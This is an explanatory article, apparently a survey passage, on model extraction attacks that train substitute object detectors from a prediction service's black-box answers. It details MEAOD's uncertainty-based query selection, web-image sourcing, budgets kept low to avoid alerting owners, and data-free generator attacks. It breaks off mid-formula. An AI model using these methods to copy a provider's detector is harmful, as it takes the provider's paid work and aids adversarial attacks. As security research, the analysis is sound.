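# Model extraction attacks on object detectors: how a substitute is trained from black-box queries and how close it comes

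## Object detectors, prediction services and what counts as a copy

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns the position and category of each object in it. Self-driving cars use detectors to locate pedestrians and traffic signs, and factories use them for inspection. Training one takes a large collection of images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest. That work is expensive, so many companies keep the finished detector on their own servers and sell access to it as a prediction service, also known as machine learning as a service. A customer uploads an image and gets back the detector's output.

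In a model extraction attack, a customer of the service uses its answers to train a replacement. The attacker collects images, sends them to the deployed detector (the victim detector) and records the boxes and categories that come back. The attacker then trains another detector, the substitute, on those images, using the returned boxes and categories as pseudo-labels in place of a human annotator's labels. The attacker never sees the victim's code, internal parameters or training images.

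Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from image classifiers, simpler models that assign one category to a whole image. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on stealing the behavior of machine-learning models, 47 of which attack image classifiers. Work on detectors is recent and scattered. It borrows its terms from the classifier papers, and some of those terms fit detectors poorly.

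### What the client of a detector sees

For each object it finds, a detector returns a category such as "car", four numbers that define a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. The number of entries depends on the image, from none for a blank wall to perhaps twenty for a street scene.

A detector's network produces far more boxes than appear in its final output. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and categories in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. Both kinds produce many candidate boxes, often thousands, and many of these are slightly shifted versions of the same box. Each candidate has scores for all the categories the detector can recognize.

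Cleaning this up requires a measure of how much two boxes overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose an annotator draws a box around a dog with corners at (100, 100) and (200, 200), in pixels, and a detector returns a box with corners at (110, 110) and (210, 210). Each box covers 100 × 100 = 10,000 square pixels. They share the square between (110, 110) and (200, 200), which is 90 × 90 = 8,100. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,100 = 11,900, so the IoU is 8,100 / 11,900, or about 0.68. The detection counts as correct if the threshold is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.75 turns it into two errors, a missed dog and a false detection, even though the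 box is off by only a tenth of the dog's width and height.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses the same measure to remove duplicates. Before it runs, the software usually throws away every candidate whose confidence falls below a threshold. NMS then keeps the most confident remaining candidate and deletes all others of the same category that overlap it by more than a set IoU. It moves on to the next most confident survivor and repeats the step until it has dealt with every candidate. (Some newer designs do without NMS.)

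The client receives only the boxes that remain after thresholding and NMS. This is convenient for an ordinary customer, but it hides most of what the network computed from an attacker. A box marked "truck, 0.62" doesn't show whether "bus" came second at 0.30 or no other class stood out. A missing box is even harder to interpret, because the network may have found nothing in that region, it may have produced a candidate just under the threshold, or NMS may have treated two people standing close together as one.

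### Scoring a detector

Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold makes the detector return more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Average precision summarizes the whole trade-off between precision and recall for one category. For example, a detector might return five "car" boxes on a test set with four cars. In descending order of confidence, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Recall rises to 0.25 at precision 1, 0.5 at precision 1, and 0.75 at precision 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth car, so the last quarter of the recall range adds 0. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69.

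The mean of this figure over all categories is the mean average precision, mAP. Since "correct" depends on IoU, mAP also needs an IoU threshold. mAP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. mAP50:95 is the average of mAP at ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box around the dog would count as correct at the four lowest thresholds but not at the other six.

The choice between mAP50 and mAP50:95 matters for judging a copy, because mAP50 counts loosely placed boxes as correct. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) used *SODM*, an attack that queries the victim with synthetic images, to train a Faster R-CNN substitute. It reached 94% of the victim's mAP50 but only 82% of its mAP50:95, so it had learned the approximate positions of objects much better than their exact positions.

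### What the attacker knows, sends and receives

*MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attack that selects real images to send, gives a fairly detailed threat model (a set of assumptions about the attacker) for detectors. The attacker can submit any image through the public interface and receives boxes, categories and confidence scores. The attacker also knows which categories the victim can detect, from the documentation or from trial and error, and has a pool of unlabeled images that resemble the victim's training data. Making the copy must take less time and computing power than making the original did, and the number of images sent (the query budget) must stay low enough not to alert the owner.

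Other papers assume an attacker with less information. Zhang and colleagues assume no advance knowledge of the categories or the training data, and they describe detector services as returning only locations and hard labels, which are categories without probabilities. But the first step of their procedure keeps the categories that the victim reports with a confidence above 0.8, so the attack as published needs some kind of score. Leao (2026) describes a later attack on detectors, OD-Copycat, as working from hard labels alone.

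Papers define "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. Li and colleagues call an attack gray-box if the attacker knows the victim's architecture and can train a substitute of the same design, and black-box if the attacker has to guess the architecture. In both cases the attacker learns about the victim's behavior only through queries. Zhang and colleagues base the distinction on access to data instead. They class the earlier attack in *Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) as gray-box because it requires some access to the victim's training distribution. General surveys use looser definitions. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge of the model's structure or parameters.

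The black-box attacker in *MEAOD* has images much like the victim's, while the attacker in *SODM* does not. However, the highest-scoring substitute in *SODM* has the same architecture as its victim, which would make that result gray-box in Li and colleagues' terms. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that comparing two attacks is only meaningful if both assume the same knowledge of the victim's data, outputs and architecture. When they sorted the 47 classifier papers this way, the largest comparable group had at most 11. Only a handful of detector attacks have been published, so few pairs will meet this condition. Oliynyk and colleagues add that papers often fail to report whether the substitute started from a public model already trained on similar images. Starting from such a model can improve the substitute without any help from the victim.

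Money is the most obvious motive for an attack. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that a customer who pays per query can copy the model once and then make predictions for free. This hurts a provider that plans to recover its training costs through future query charges. The copy could also power a cheaper rival service.

Other attackers want the copy to learn about the original. They can inspect every parameter of a model on their own machine and compute how each pixel affects its output. This makes it far easier to craft adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer), which they can then try on the original. A local copy may also help them work out which images the original was trained on. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this motive reconnaissance, as distinct from theft,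 in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

### Scoring well and agreeing with the victim

A thief wants correct answers. Where the victim errs, the thief would prefer the substitute to get it right. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a substitute that errs in the same places, because the errors are the object of study. Jagielski and colleagues therefore separate accuracy from fidelity. For a classifier $f$, a copy $\hat f$ and $N$ test images $x_i$ with true categories $y_i$, the usual definitions are

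$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big),\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy compares the copy with the truth, and fidelity compares it with the victim, mistakes included. "Agreement" is a plainer name for the latter. The most demanding goal is functional equivalence, which requires identical outputs on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks this takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width.

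Two detectors can be equally accurate and still disagree on many objects, because detectors miss a lot. If two detectors find the same 60 of 100 objects, they also miss the same 40 and agree on every object. But if one finds objects 1 to 60 and the other finds objects 41 to 100, they have only 20 finds in common, the smallest overlap possible (60 + 60 − 100), and each finds 40 objects that the other misses. If their successes were statistically independent, the expected overlap would be 36. Both detectors have a recall of 0.6 in all of these cases, and they get the same score when tested against human annotations, provided that their false boxes and confidence rankings also match up.

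Two classifiers with similar accuracy often have less room to disagree. If each is right on 95 of the same 100 images, both must be right on at least 90. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, on photographs of house-number digits, a copy made with 4,000 queries had an accuracy of 97.07% and a fidelity of 97.61%, so either number would have been a fair estimate of the other. The victim detectors in *MEAOD* had mAP50 scores between 0.55 and 0.79. mAP is not the percentage of correct answers, so the same arithmetic does not apply exactly, but scores in that range leave plenty of room for two detectors to make different mistakes.

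A substitute trained on the victim's own boxes is unlikely to fall at the bottom of the range. How far above it falls has to be tested, and mAP can't show this. Detector papers still tend to report relative mAP, which is the substitute's mAP divided by the victim's on the same test images. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio "fidelity", but it measures accuracy. The two detectors that share only 20 finds could have a relative mAP of 100%.

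Randomness in training probably also limits how closely a substitute can agree with its target. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a classifier of clothing images on the same labeled data, varying only the initial parameters, the order of the training images and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Agreement on ordinary test images was 93.4%, on a task where accuracy was about 90%. Fixing the initial parameters and the image order raised agreement to only 93.7%. On adversarial examples, which matter most for reconnaissance, agreement was 67.1% with nothing fixed and 73.6% with both fixed. These figures are for small classifiers. Training a detector involves the same kinds of randomness, so a similar limit seems likely, though it could be much higher or lower.

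### From copying classifiers to copying detectors

Current research on model extraction goes back to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models (decision trees and logistic regressions) hosted by Amazon and BigML. Their copies, made with 650 to 4,013 queries, matched the originals on every input tested. *Copycat CNN* (2018) extended the idea to deep image classifiers and found that ordinary photographs unrelated to the victim's task worked well enough as queries. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used only generated images and reached 99% and 92% of the victim's accuracy on two benchmarks of small pictures, with 2 million and 20 million queries respectively. *Imitated Detectors* (2022) was the first attack on object detectors, and Li and colleagues knew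 of no other when they wrote *MEAOD* in 2023.

Some of that six-year lag has technical causes, and the most serious is probably that detectors don't normally return a full list of probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues could copy a logistic regression almost instantly because its confidence value is a known function of the inputs. A model with $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknown parameters, and each query supplies one equation, so $d+1$ queries are normally enough to solve for them. Deep classifiers can't be solved this way, but a full list of probabilities still helps the attacker. Truong and colleagues use it to reconstruct the network's raw scores and estimate in which direction to adjust their generated images. *Black-Box Dissector*, which proposes a remedy for classifiers, reports that existing classifier attacks suffer "catastrophic performance degradation" when a service returns only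 hard labels. A detector normally returns one category and at most one score per surviving box. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot train the substitute to match the victim's raw outputs and has to use the ordinary training objective for the substitute's architecture.

The length of a detector's output also varies. Two classifiers with ten categories each return ten numbers, which can be subtracted directly, but two detectors may return seven and nine boxes for the same image, so the boxes have to be matched before they can be compared. Missed objects are especially awkward because the output doesn't show that anything is missing. If the victim misses a cyclist, the substitute will learn from that image that cyclists are background.

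A detector has to both classify an object and locate it, and it can do one well and the other badly. Methods for reducing the number of queries needed to extract a classifier typically look for images on which the substitute gives two categories similar scores. Such a method will pass over an image in which the substitute classifies a bicycle with high confidence but misplaces the edge of its box. Li and colleagues adapted one of these methods, CloudLeak, to detectors, and the results were mixed compared with choosing images at random. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) treats predicting box coordinates as a separate problem and reports that the choice of training objective was one of the keys to successful extraction.

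Finally, a classifier assigns a category to any image, even static, and *Copycat CNN* depends on this. A detector generally returns an empty list when an image contains no familiar object. Li and colleagues attribute the empty list to NMS. Li, Pu and colleagues give an explanation that looks more accurate in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*: the software filters out low-confidence boxes, and unfamiliar images seldom produce any other kind. NMS alone would remove duplicate boxes but keep a lone low-confidence one.

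When a detector returns an empty list, the attacker has used up a query and learned very little. Zhang and colleagues tried Knockoff Nets, a classifier attack that queries with public images, on a detector. After 35,780 queries the substitute reached 27% of the victim's mAP50, compared with 93% for their own attack after 8,993. The comparison is rough because they ran the competing method themselves and describe its images only as a "public dataset", and the gap may have causes other than empty answers. Still, it suggests that a large set of images is of little use to an attacker unless the images contain objects the victim can detect.

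## Choosing real images to send to the victim

Photographs of streets, pets and furniture are easy to find, so an attacker copying an ordinary detector will often have far more images than queries and must choose which images to send. Li and colleagues call this the data-sufficient setting. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only 18% used images from the same problem domain as the victim's training data, rather than that data itself, unrelated photographs or artificial images. They consider attacks with same-domain images potentially the most threatening because such images are widely available.

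### Active learning with the victim as annotator

Legitimate developers face the same choice, because they can afford to annotate only some of their images. A common answer is active learning, in which the developer uses the partly trained model to help choose which images to annotate next. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes the usual loop. The developer starts with a small, randomly chosen set of annotated images and a large pool of unannotated ones. In each round, the developer trains the detector, uses it to pick a fixed number of images from the pool, has an annotator (the "oracle") annotate them, and adds them to the training set. One selection method is better than another if it produces a better detector from the same number of annotated images.

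*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) pointed out that model extraction fits this loop if the victim replaces the annotator. That paper deals with classifiers, and its attacker generates the queries. MEAOD applies the idea to detectors and selects its queries from a pool of existing photographs.

The first stage of MEAOD runs in rounds. In each round, the attacker runs the current substitute on every pool image not yet sent to the victim and gives each one an uncertainty score. The attacker then sends the highest-scoring images to the victim, adds the answers to the query set and trains the substitute on the whole set. Scoring uses no queries because it involves only the substitute, but the attacker has to run the substitute on the entire remaining pool every round. In the first round the query set is still empty, so the ranking depends entirely on the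 substitute's initial weights.

### The uncertainty score

The score has a part for classification and a part for localization. For each object $o_i$ that the substitute detects in an image, the classification uncertainty is

$$U_c(o_i)=C_{obj}(o_i)\cdot\big(1-(p_1-p_2)\big)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest category probabilities, and $C_{obj}$ is the objectness, the substitute's confidence that the box contains any object at all. If the top two categories are nearly tied, the bracket is close to 1. If one category is far ahead, it is close to 0. Multiplying by the objectness plays down boxes that probably contain only background.

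The localization uncertainty compares the candidate boxes that the substitute proposes for the same object:

$$U_p(o_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\text{IoU}(b_{i,0},b_{i,j})\big).$$

Here $b_{i,0}$ is the most confident box and the $b_{i,j}$ are the others. NMS would normally delete these others, but the substitute runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can read them before that happens. Boxes that lie almost on top of one another add little to the sum, and scattered boxes add a lot. The score of the whole image $x$ is the product of the two uncertainties, summed over its objects:

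$$U(x)=\sum_{i}U_c(o_i)\cdot U_p(o_i).$$

Suppose an image contains one bicycle that looks like a motorcycle. The substitute gives it an objectness of 0.9 and category probabilities of 0.50 for "bicycle" and 0.40 for "motorcycle". The classification uncertainty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.10)² = 0.729. Three other candidate boxes overlap the best one with IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the localization uncertainty is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. The image scores 0.729 × 0.9, or about 0.656. The table compares it with two other invented images.

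| Image | Objectness | Top two probabilities | IoUs with the best box | $U_c$ | $U_p$ | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bicycle resembling a motorcycle | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| One obvious bicycle, badly placed boxes | 0.95 | 0.97, 0.02 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.0024 | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| Ten similar cars in a car park | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2 each | 0.5 each | 1.0 |

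The bicycle, whose category is obvious, has the most scattered boxes of the three but ranks last by a wide margin. Li and colleagues added the localization term to catch such boxes, but MEAOD multiplies it by the category uncertainty, so an object with a clear category scores low even when its box is wrong. In effect, the localization term only reorders objects whose category is already in doubt. Adding the two uncertainties, or ranking images separately by each, would have avoided this.

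The car park ranks first, although none of its cars scores especially high, because an image's score is the sum of its objects' scores. Ten objects at 0.1 each total 1.0, which is more than one object at 0.656. The localization term is also a sum, over candidate boxes, so an object with many slightly different candidates can outscore one with a few very different ones.

### Why a sum favors crowded images

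Except for the objectness factor, MEAOD's classification term comes from *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* by Brust, Käding and Denzler (2018), who wanted to save work for human annotators. They scored each image by the sum, the average or the maximum of its object scores, and tested these methods on VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 annotated categories. They took a small YOLO detector that had already learned 17 of the categories and trained it on the other three with new images, chosen in batches of ten. After 100 new images, mAP on the new categories was 14.3% with the sum and 12.4% with random choice. After 250, it was 22.7% and 21.9%. Most VOC images show a single object, but the seven that the sum ranked highest all contained at least three objects. Brust and colleagues attribute the sum's quick progress to the extra boxes that such images bring.

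Probst, Raza and Rodner (2022), in *Evaluating Zero-cost Active Learning for Object Detection*, later trained Faster R-CNN detectors on the same dataset, starting from ten annotated images. A similar gap between the top two categories was again the best measure of uncertainty, but this time it worked best with the maximum, which scores an image by its single most uncertain object. Two other common measures, the entropy and the variance of the category probabilities, often did worse than random choice. The two studies differ in detector, starting point and number of images, so they don't settle which aggregation is best, but they suggest that an attacker can't count on a reasonable-looking uncertainty score to beat random choice.

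The sum makes more sense for an attacker than for someone who pays annotators. Drawing twelve boxes takes an annotator longer than drawing two, so a method that picks crowded images may save less money than it seems to. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection*, found that when they measured cost in boxes, leading methods for selecting whole images did not beat random choice on Faster R-CNN. MEAOD's query budget counts images, so a crowded street uses one query however many boxes come back. Part of MEAOD's advantage may therefore come simply from collecting more boxes per query. Ranking images by the number of boxes the substitute finds in them, with no measure of uncertainty, would test this, but Li and colleagues include no such baseline.

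The score also doesn't measure how similar the chosen images are to one another. If the substitute detects buses poorly at night, many of the highest-scoring images may show buses at night, and the fiftieth will improve it less than the first. Brust and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the pool into random batches beforehand and choosing among whole batches, whereas MEAOD takes the images with the highest scores. Li and colleagues also mention that working in rounds may cause the substitute to overfit the images added early on.

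### Web images for rare categories

An image in which the substitute detects nothing scores zero, which is often right because the victim may find nothing there either. But if the image contains an object the substitute has never learned to recognize, such as a traffic cone, the attack keeps avoiding the images it needs. Selecting by uncertainty can also worsen the imbalance between common and rare objects, even when the substitute detects the rare ones. On VOC, Liao and colleagues found that a detector trained on a first batch of 1,000 images did well mainly on the common categories, and that ordinary active learning then used most of its budget on more people.

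Brust and colleagues countered this with weights. They multiplied each object's uncertainty by

$$w_c=\frac{\text{number of objects}+\text{number of categories}}{\text{number of objects in category }c+1},$$

counted over the current training set. With 1,000 annotated objects in 20 categories, a category with 9 objects gets a weight of 102 and one with 499 objects gets about 2. After 250 images the weighted sum reached an mAP of 24.3%, compared with 22.7% without weights. This helps only if the pool contains the rare objects and the detector recognizes some of them.

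MEAOD goes outside the pool instead. When the first stage is over, the attacker counts the boxes that the victim has returned for each category and notes which categories have few. The attacker then searches the web for each of these, with a phrase made from the category's name and the setting of the task. Search results contain a lot of unsuitable pictures, so the substitute ranks them by

$$S(x)=\alpha\cdot\text{mean}(\text{Conf}(x))+\text{std}(\text{Conf}(x))\cdot\text{size}(x),$$

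where $\text{Conf}(x)$ is the set of objectness values for all boxes in the image, std is their standard deviation, size is the image size and $\alpha$ is a constant. The top images go to the victim and the rest are discarded. Li and colleagues use the mean to judge whether a picture suits the task at all. A large standard deviation indicates objects that stand out clearly from their background. They include size because larger images tend to hold more information.

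For a photograph of a street with two traffic cones, the substitute might return objectness values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For a catalogue drawing of a cone, it might return four values of 0.1, which have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0, so the drawing correctly ranks lower.

However, the formula doesn't use the category of any box. A photograph with two obvious cars and no cone could produce the same four values and rank just as high. Only the search phrase steers the selection toward cones. The filter might favor cars over cones, since the substitute detects cars easily but has seen few cones and may give them low objectness. The balance between the two terms is also unclear. If size means the number of pixels, the second term adds 400,000 to the score of a one-megapixel image with a standard deviation of 0.4, while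 the first adds at most $\alpha$.

### Victims, pools and baselines

Li and colleagues tested MEAOD on two tasks. For everyday objects, they trained the victims on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 annotated categories, keeping only the 20 categories that also occur in VOC. The attacker's pool was the VOC training set. For driving, they trained the victims on nuImages, a set of road scenes, after merging its 23 categories into ten. The attacker's pool was BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images. They gave VOC and BDD100K to the attacker because these have fewer categories and lower image quality than the victims' datasets, and they scored every substitute on the victim's dataset. In all runs discussed here, the attacker was allowed 10,000 queries, with 6,000 images from the pool in one stage and 4,000 from the web in the other.

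The setup is fairly favorable to the attacker for everyday objects. VOC covers every category the victim detects, and other researchers have already curated the VOC images for object detection. An attacker who had to gather photographs of, say, defects on a particular production line would have a harder time.

One baseline picks images from the pool at random. The other adapts an attack on classifiers from *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The original attack looks for images on which a classifier has low confidence, because these lie near the boundary between two categories and reveal the most about where it runs. It also alters images to push them toward that boundary before sending them to the victim. In tests on commercial services, this worked much better than random images. With 2,550 queries to a flower classifier on Google's AutoML service, the substitute reached 88.14%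 accuracy, compared with 60.10% from random images and 89.22% for the victim.

Li and colleagues left out CloudLeak's altered images, which they say would affect the training of a detector. That may be sensible, but it removes much of what made CloudLeak effective, so the baseline in their tables is closer to plain low-confidence selection than to the published attack. They did not compare MEAOD with *Imitated Detectors*, because the latter's code was not public and it needs an additional text-to-image model.

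### Results when the architecture is known

The table gives mAP50 in the gray-box setting, where victim and substitute share an architecture, with relative mAP in brackets. The victims' own mAP50 scores were 0.641 (YOLOv5) and 0.697 (YOLOv7) on COCO, and 0.719 and 0.794 on nuImages.

| Method | COCO, YOLOv5 | COCO, YOLOv7 | nuImages, YOLOv5 | nuImages, YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.399 (62.2%) | 0.382 (54.8%) | 0.505 (70.2%) | 0.439 (55.3%) |
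| Adapted CloudLeak | 0.391 (61.0%) | 0.390 (55.9%) | 0.551 (76.6%) | 0.480 (60.5%) |
| MEAOD | 0.457 (71.3%) | 0.455 (65.3%) | 0.579 (80.5%) | 0.554 (69.7%) |

MEAOD has the highest score in every column. The abstract of the paper puts its extraction performance at "over 70%" for 10,000 queries, but that holds for only two of these four cases. YOLOv7 on COCO reaches 65.3%, and YOLOv7 on nuImages falls just short at 69.7%. (Substitutes with a different architecture from the victim's do about as well.)

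On COCO, the YOLOv7 substitute reached an mAP50 of 0.455, practically the same as the YOLOv5 substitute's 0.457. Its score is a lower percentage of its victim's because the YOLOv7 victim was better. On nuImages, copying the better victim produced a slightly worse substitute. At this budget, copying the stronger detector therefore didn't improve the substitute's absolute accuracy, perhaps because the images limited the result more than the quality of the victim's answers did.

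Adapted CloudLeak clearly beat random choice on nuImages but hardly differed from it on COCO. With YOLOv7 on COCO, its mAP50 was slightly higher than random choice's, but its mAP50:95 was much lower, at 0.192 against 0.233. Either the low-confidence images trained the substitute to place boxes badly, or something went wrong in that run. MEAOD scored 0.302 on the same measure. Li and colleagues give no mAP50:95 for the victims, so we can't calculate what share of the victim's precision in placing boxes any of these substitutes retained.

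### How much of the gain comes from selection

The comparison above overstates the value of MEAOD's selection, because the full attack also repairs some of the victim's labels before training and the baselines do not. An ablation study, in which Li and colleagues switched parts of the attack on and off, separates the two. It uses YOLOv5 for victim and substitute, with the same query budget. These are the rows without label repair:

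| Selection | COCO mAP50 | COCO mAP50:95 | nuImages mAP50 | nuImages mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.399 | 0.239 | 0.505 | 0.305 |
| Active learning (A) | 0.428 | 0.247 | 0.529 | 0.317 |
| Random choice plus web images (B) | 0.396 | 0.242 | 0.495 | 0.299 |
| Active learning plus web images (AB) | 0.428 | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.351 |

Active learning alone raised mAP50 by 0.029 on COCO and 0.024 on nuImages. The substitute's mAP rose from 62.2% to 66.8% of the victim's on COCO and from 70.2% to 73.6% on nuImages. Both stages together brought the nuImages figure to 79.8%. Selection accounts for nearly all of MEAOD's advantage over random choice on nuImages and about half on COCO, where label repair supplies the rest.

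With web images (row B), mAP50 was slightly lower than with random choice on both datasets, by 0.003 and 0.010. These drops may be noise, since they are small and the table gives a single figure for each setting with no spread over repeated runs. Even so, they do not support Li and colleagues' claim that the comparison demonstrates the effectiveness of web images. If the 3:2 split also applied here, the 4,000 web images replaced 4,000 ordinary pool images without improving the substitute.

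Combined with active learning, web images helped on nuImages, where mAP50 rose from 0.529 to 0.574. On COCO, mAP50 stayed at 0.428, although mAP50:95 improved a little. The difference is plausible because VOC already contains all 20 of the victim's categories, so web images could add little. A pool of driving images mostly shows cars and pedestrians, and Li and colleagues name traffic cones and signs as examples of objects it is likely to lack. mAP also gives every category equal weight, so with ten categories, an improvement of 0.15 in each of three rare ones would raise the average by 0.045, the whole gain on nuImages. It remains unclear why web images help after active learning but not after random choice.

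The ablation also allows a comparison, which Li and colleagues don't discuss, between MEAOD's selection score, designed for detectors, and CloudLeak's, designed for classifiers. On nuImages, adapted CloudLeak reached an mAP50 of 0.551 and MEAOD's active learning alone reached 0.529. On COCO, MEAOD's active learning did better, with 0.428 against 0.391 for CloudLeak. These mixed results are weak evidence that detectors need their own selection score, and they are perhaps not surprising given how the product in MEAOD's formula treats badly placed boxes.

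### What random choice already achieves

Across the four gray-box cases, choosing images from the pool at random yields between 79% and 87% of the mAP50 that the complete MEAOD attack yields. Because random selection takes no skill, those figures are probably a good starting point for judging the risk to a deployed detector.

For COCO, part of the explanation may be the size of the pool. Li and colleagues don't specify which release of VOC they used, but the combination that Liao and colleagues describe as common practice has 16,551 training images. With 10,000 queries, the attacker would cover 60% of that pool. A random selection of 10,000 images would then share about 6,000, on average, with any 10,000 chosen by active learning, which leaves little room for a difference. *MEAOD* lists 93,690 images in a cost table for the attack on nuImages, apparently the attacker's whole collection, and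 10,000 queries cover only 11% of them. If the size of the pool were the main constraint, active learning should have gained more on nuImages than on COCO, but it gained slightly less.

Selection may matter more when queries are scarcer. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), which studies models that classify the nodes of a network, found that its selection method gained most over random choice at small budgets. With few queries it covered more categories than random choice did, but with larger budgets both methods covered all of them. Yu and colleagues also report that CloudLeak's advantage shrinks as queries increase, but only some of their results show this. On traffic signs, the attack's lead over random images fell from 22 percentage points at 1,290 queries to 6 at 2,150. On flowers, the lead grew with every increase in the budget, from 6 points to 9.

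The source of the images seems to matter more than how the attacker chooses among them. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A substitute trained on 1,000 of the victim's own training images came within 1 to 4 percentage points of one trained on 10,000 images from a similar but harder collection. Li and colleagues argue that, for detectors, being able to gather good query images matters more than knowing the victim's architecture.

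For the COCO experiment, MEAOD ignores VOC's human annotations, which cover all 20 categories, and queries the victim for new ones to simulate an attacker who has only unlabeled photographs. A real attacker with VOC could train a detector on the human annotations without querying the victim, and that detector might also reach a good part of the victim's mAP50 on COCO. Li and colleagues report no such control, so the 62.2% for random choice shows how useful the substitute is but not how much of that usefulness came from the victim.

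## Generating images when the attacker has none

MEAOD's attacker starts with a large pool of photographs that resemble the victim's training data. Other attackers may have no such pool because the right images are private or too expensive to collect, so they must make their own query images. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call extraction without any real data the most challenging scenario. Four attacks on detectors rely on artificial images, but not all of them are clearly data-free. Li and colleagues write in *MEAOD* that Imitated Detectors needs a few real samples, although their later paper on protecting detectors lists it as data-free.

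### Why noise teaches little about a detector

Random pixels can be enough to extract a classifier. Truong and colleagues sent random inputs to a classifier of house-number digits trained on the SVHN dataset, and the substitute they trained on its answers reached over 84% accuracy on real digits. CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, was harder. The victim's accuracy there was 95.5%. A substitute reached 93.5% with queries from CIFAR-100, a dataset with the same origin, but at most 66.6% with house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Guessing would score 10%, so the substitute learned something about the CIFAR-10 categories even from handwritten digits.

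This is possible because a classifier spreads its probabilities over all its categories for any input. If it gives a handwritten 1 a 30% chance of being an airplane and a 5% chance of being a frog, the substitute can learn that long thin shapes count toward "airplane". A detector would probably return an empty list for the same digit. The substitute can learn from this that such images are background, but it needs only a few examples to do so. More images without detections, such as static, would not help it learn where to place the edges of a box around an object.

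Research outside security suggests that output filtering is a large part of the problem. In *Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection*, Chawla, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a new detector to imitate an existing one to which they had full access. The new detector reached an mAP of 0.313 with images from an unrelated domain and 0.450 with images synthesized from the existing detector. Someone who has the whole network, and not just the filtered boxes, can therefore learn a fair amount from it using unrelated images. A black-box attacker can't use the synthesis method, because it works on the detector's internals.

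### Imitated Detectors: generated objects and a few real images

Liang and colleagues used generated images in 2022. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker in that work has a few real samples and a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. The attacker generates objects with the model, combines them into images, and sends those to the victim.

Li and colleagues argue that the generated objects may be of poor quality and that the composed images lack backgrounds, which reduces what the attacker can learn from the victim, especially if the victim works on real-world scenes. The point about backgrounds is plausible, because most of a street photograph contains no object of interest and a detector has to learn to ignore that part. In training images that show dogs on an empty surface, almost anything that isn't blank is a dog, and the edge of the box is where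 the blank area begins. A substitute trained on such images may put boxes around other things, such as cushions in a photograph of a living room.

Li and colleagues never ran the attack, so they did not measure how much the missing backgrounds matter. The text-to-image research they cite when describing the attack dates from 2020 and 2021, before Stable Diffusion, and newer generators might remove much of the quality problem.

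Zhang and colleagues ran Imitated Detectors for comparison with their own attack. With 12,000 queries, the substitute reached an mAP50 of 0.612, or 80% of the victim's. They list 25% of its data as coming from a public dataset. If that percentage refers to the query images, the attack used 3,000 real photographs.

### Training a generator against the victim

*Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) describes an attack in which a generator produces the query images, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where two networks train against each other. The technique comes from attacks on classifiers, such as the one by Truong and colleagues.

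A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The victim $V$ and the substitute $S$ both process the image, and the attacker measures how far their outputs differ with a loss $\mathcal L$. The attacker then adjusts the substitute to make the difference smaller and the generator to make it larger:

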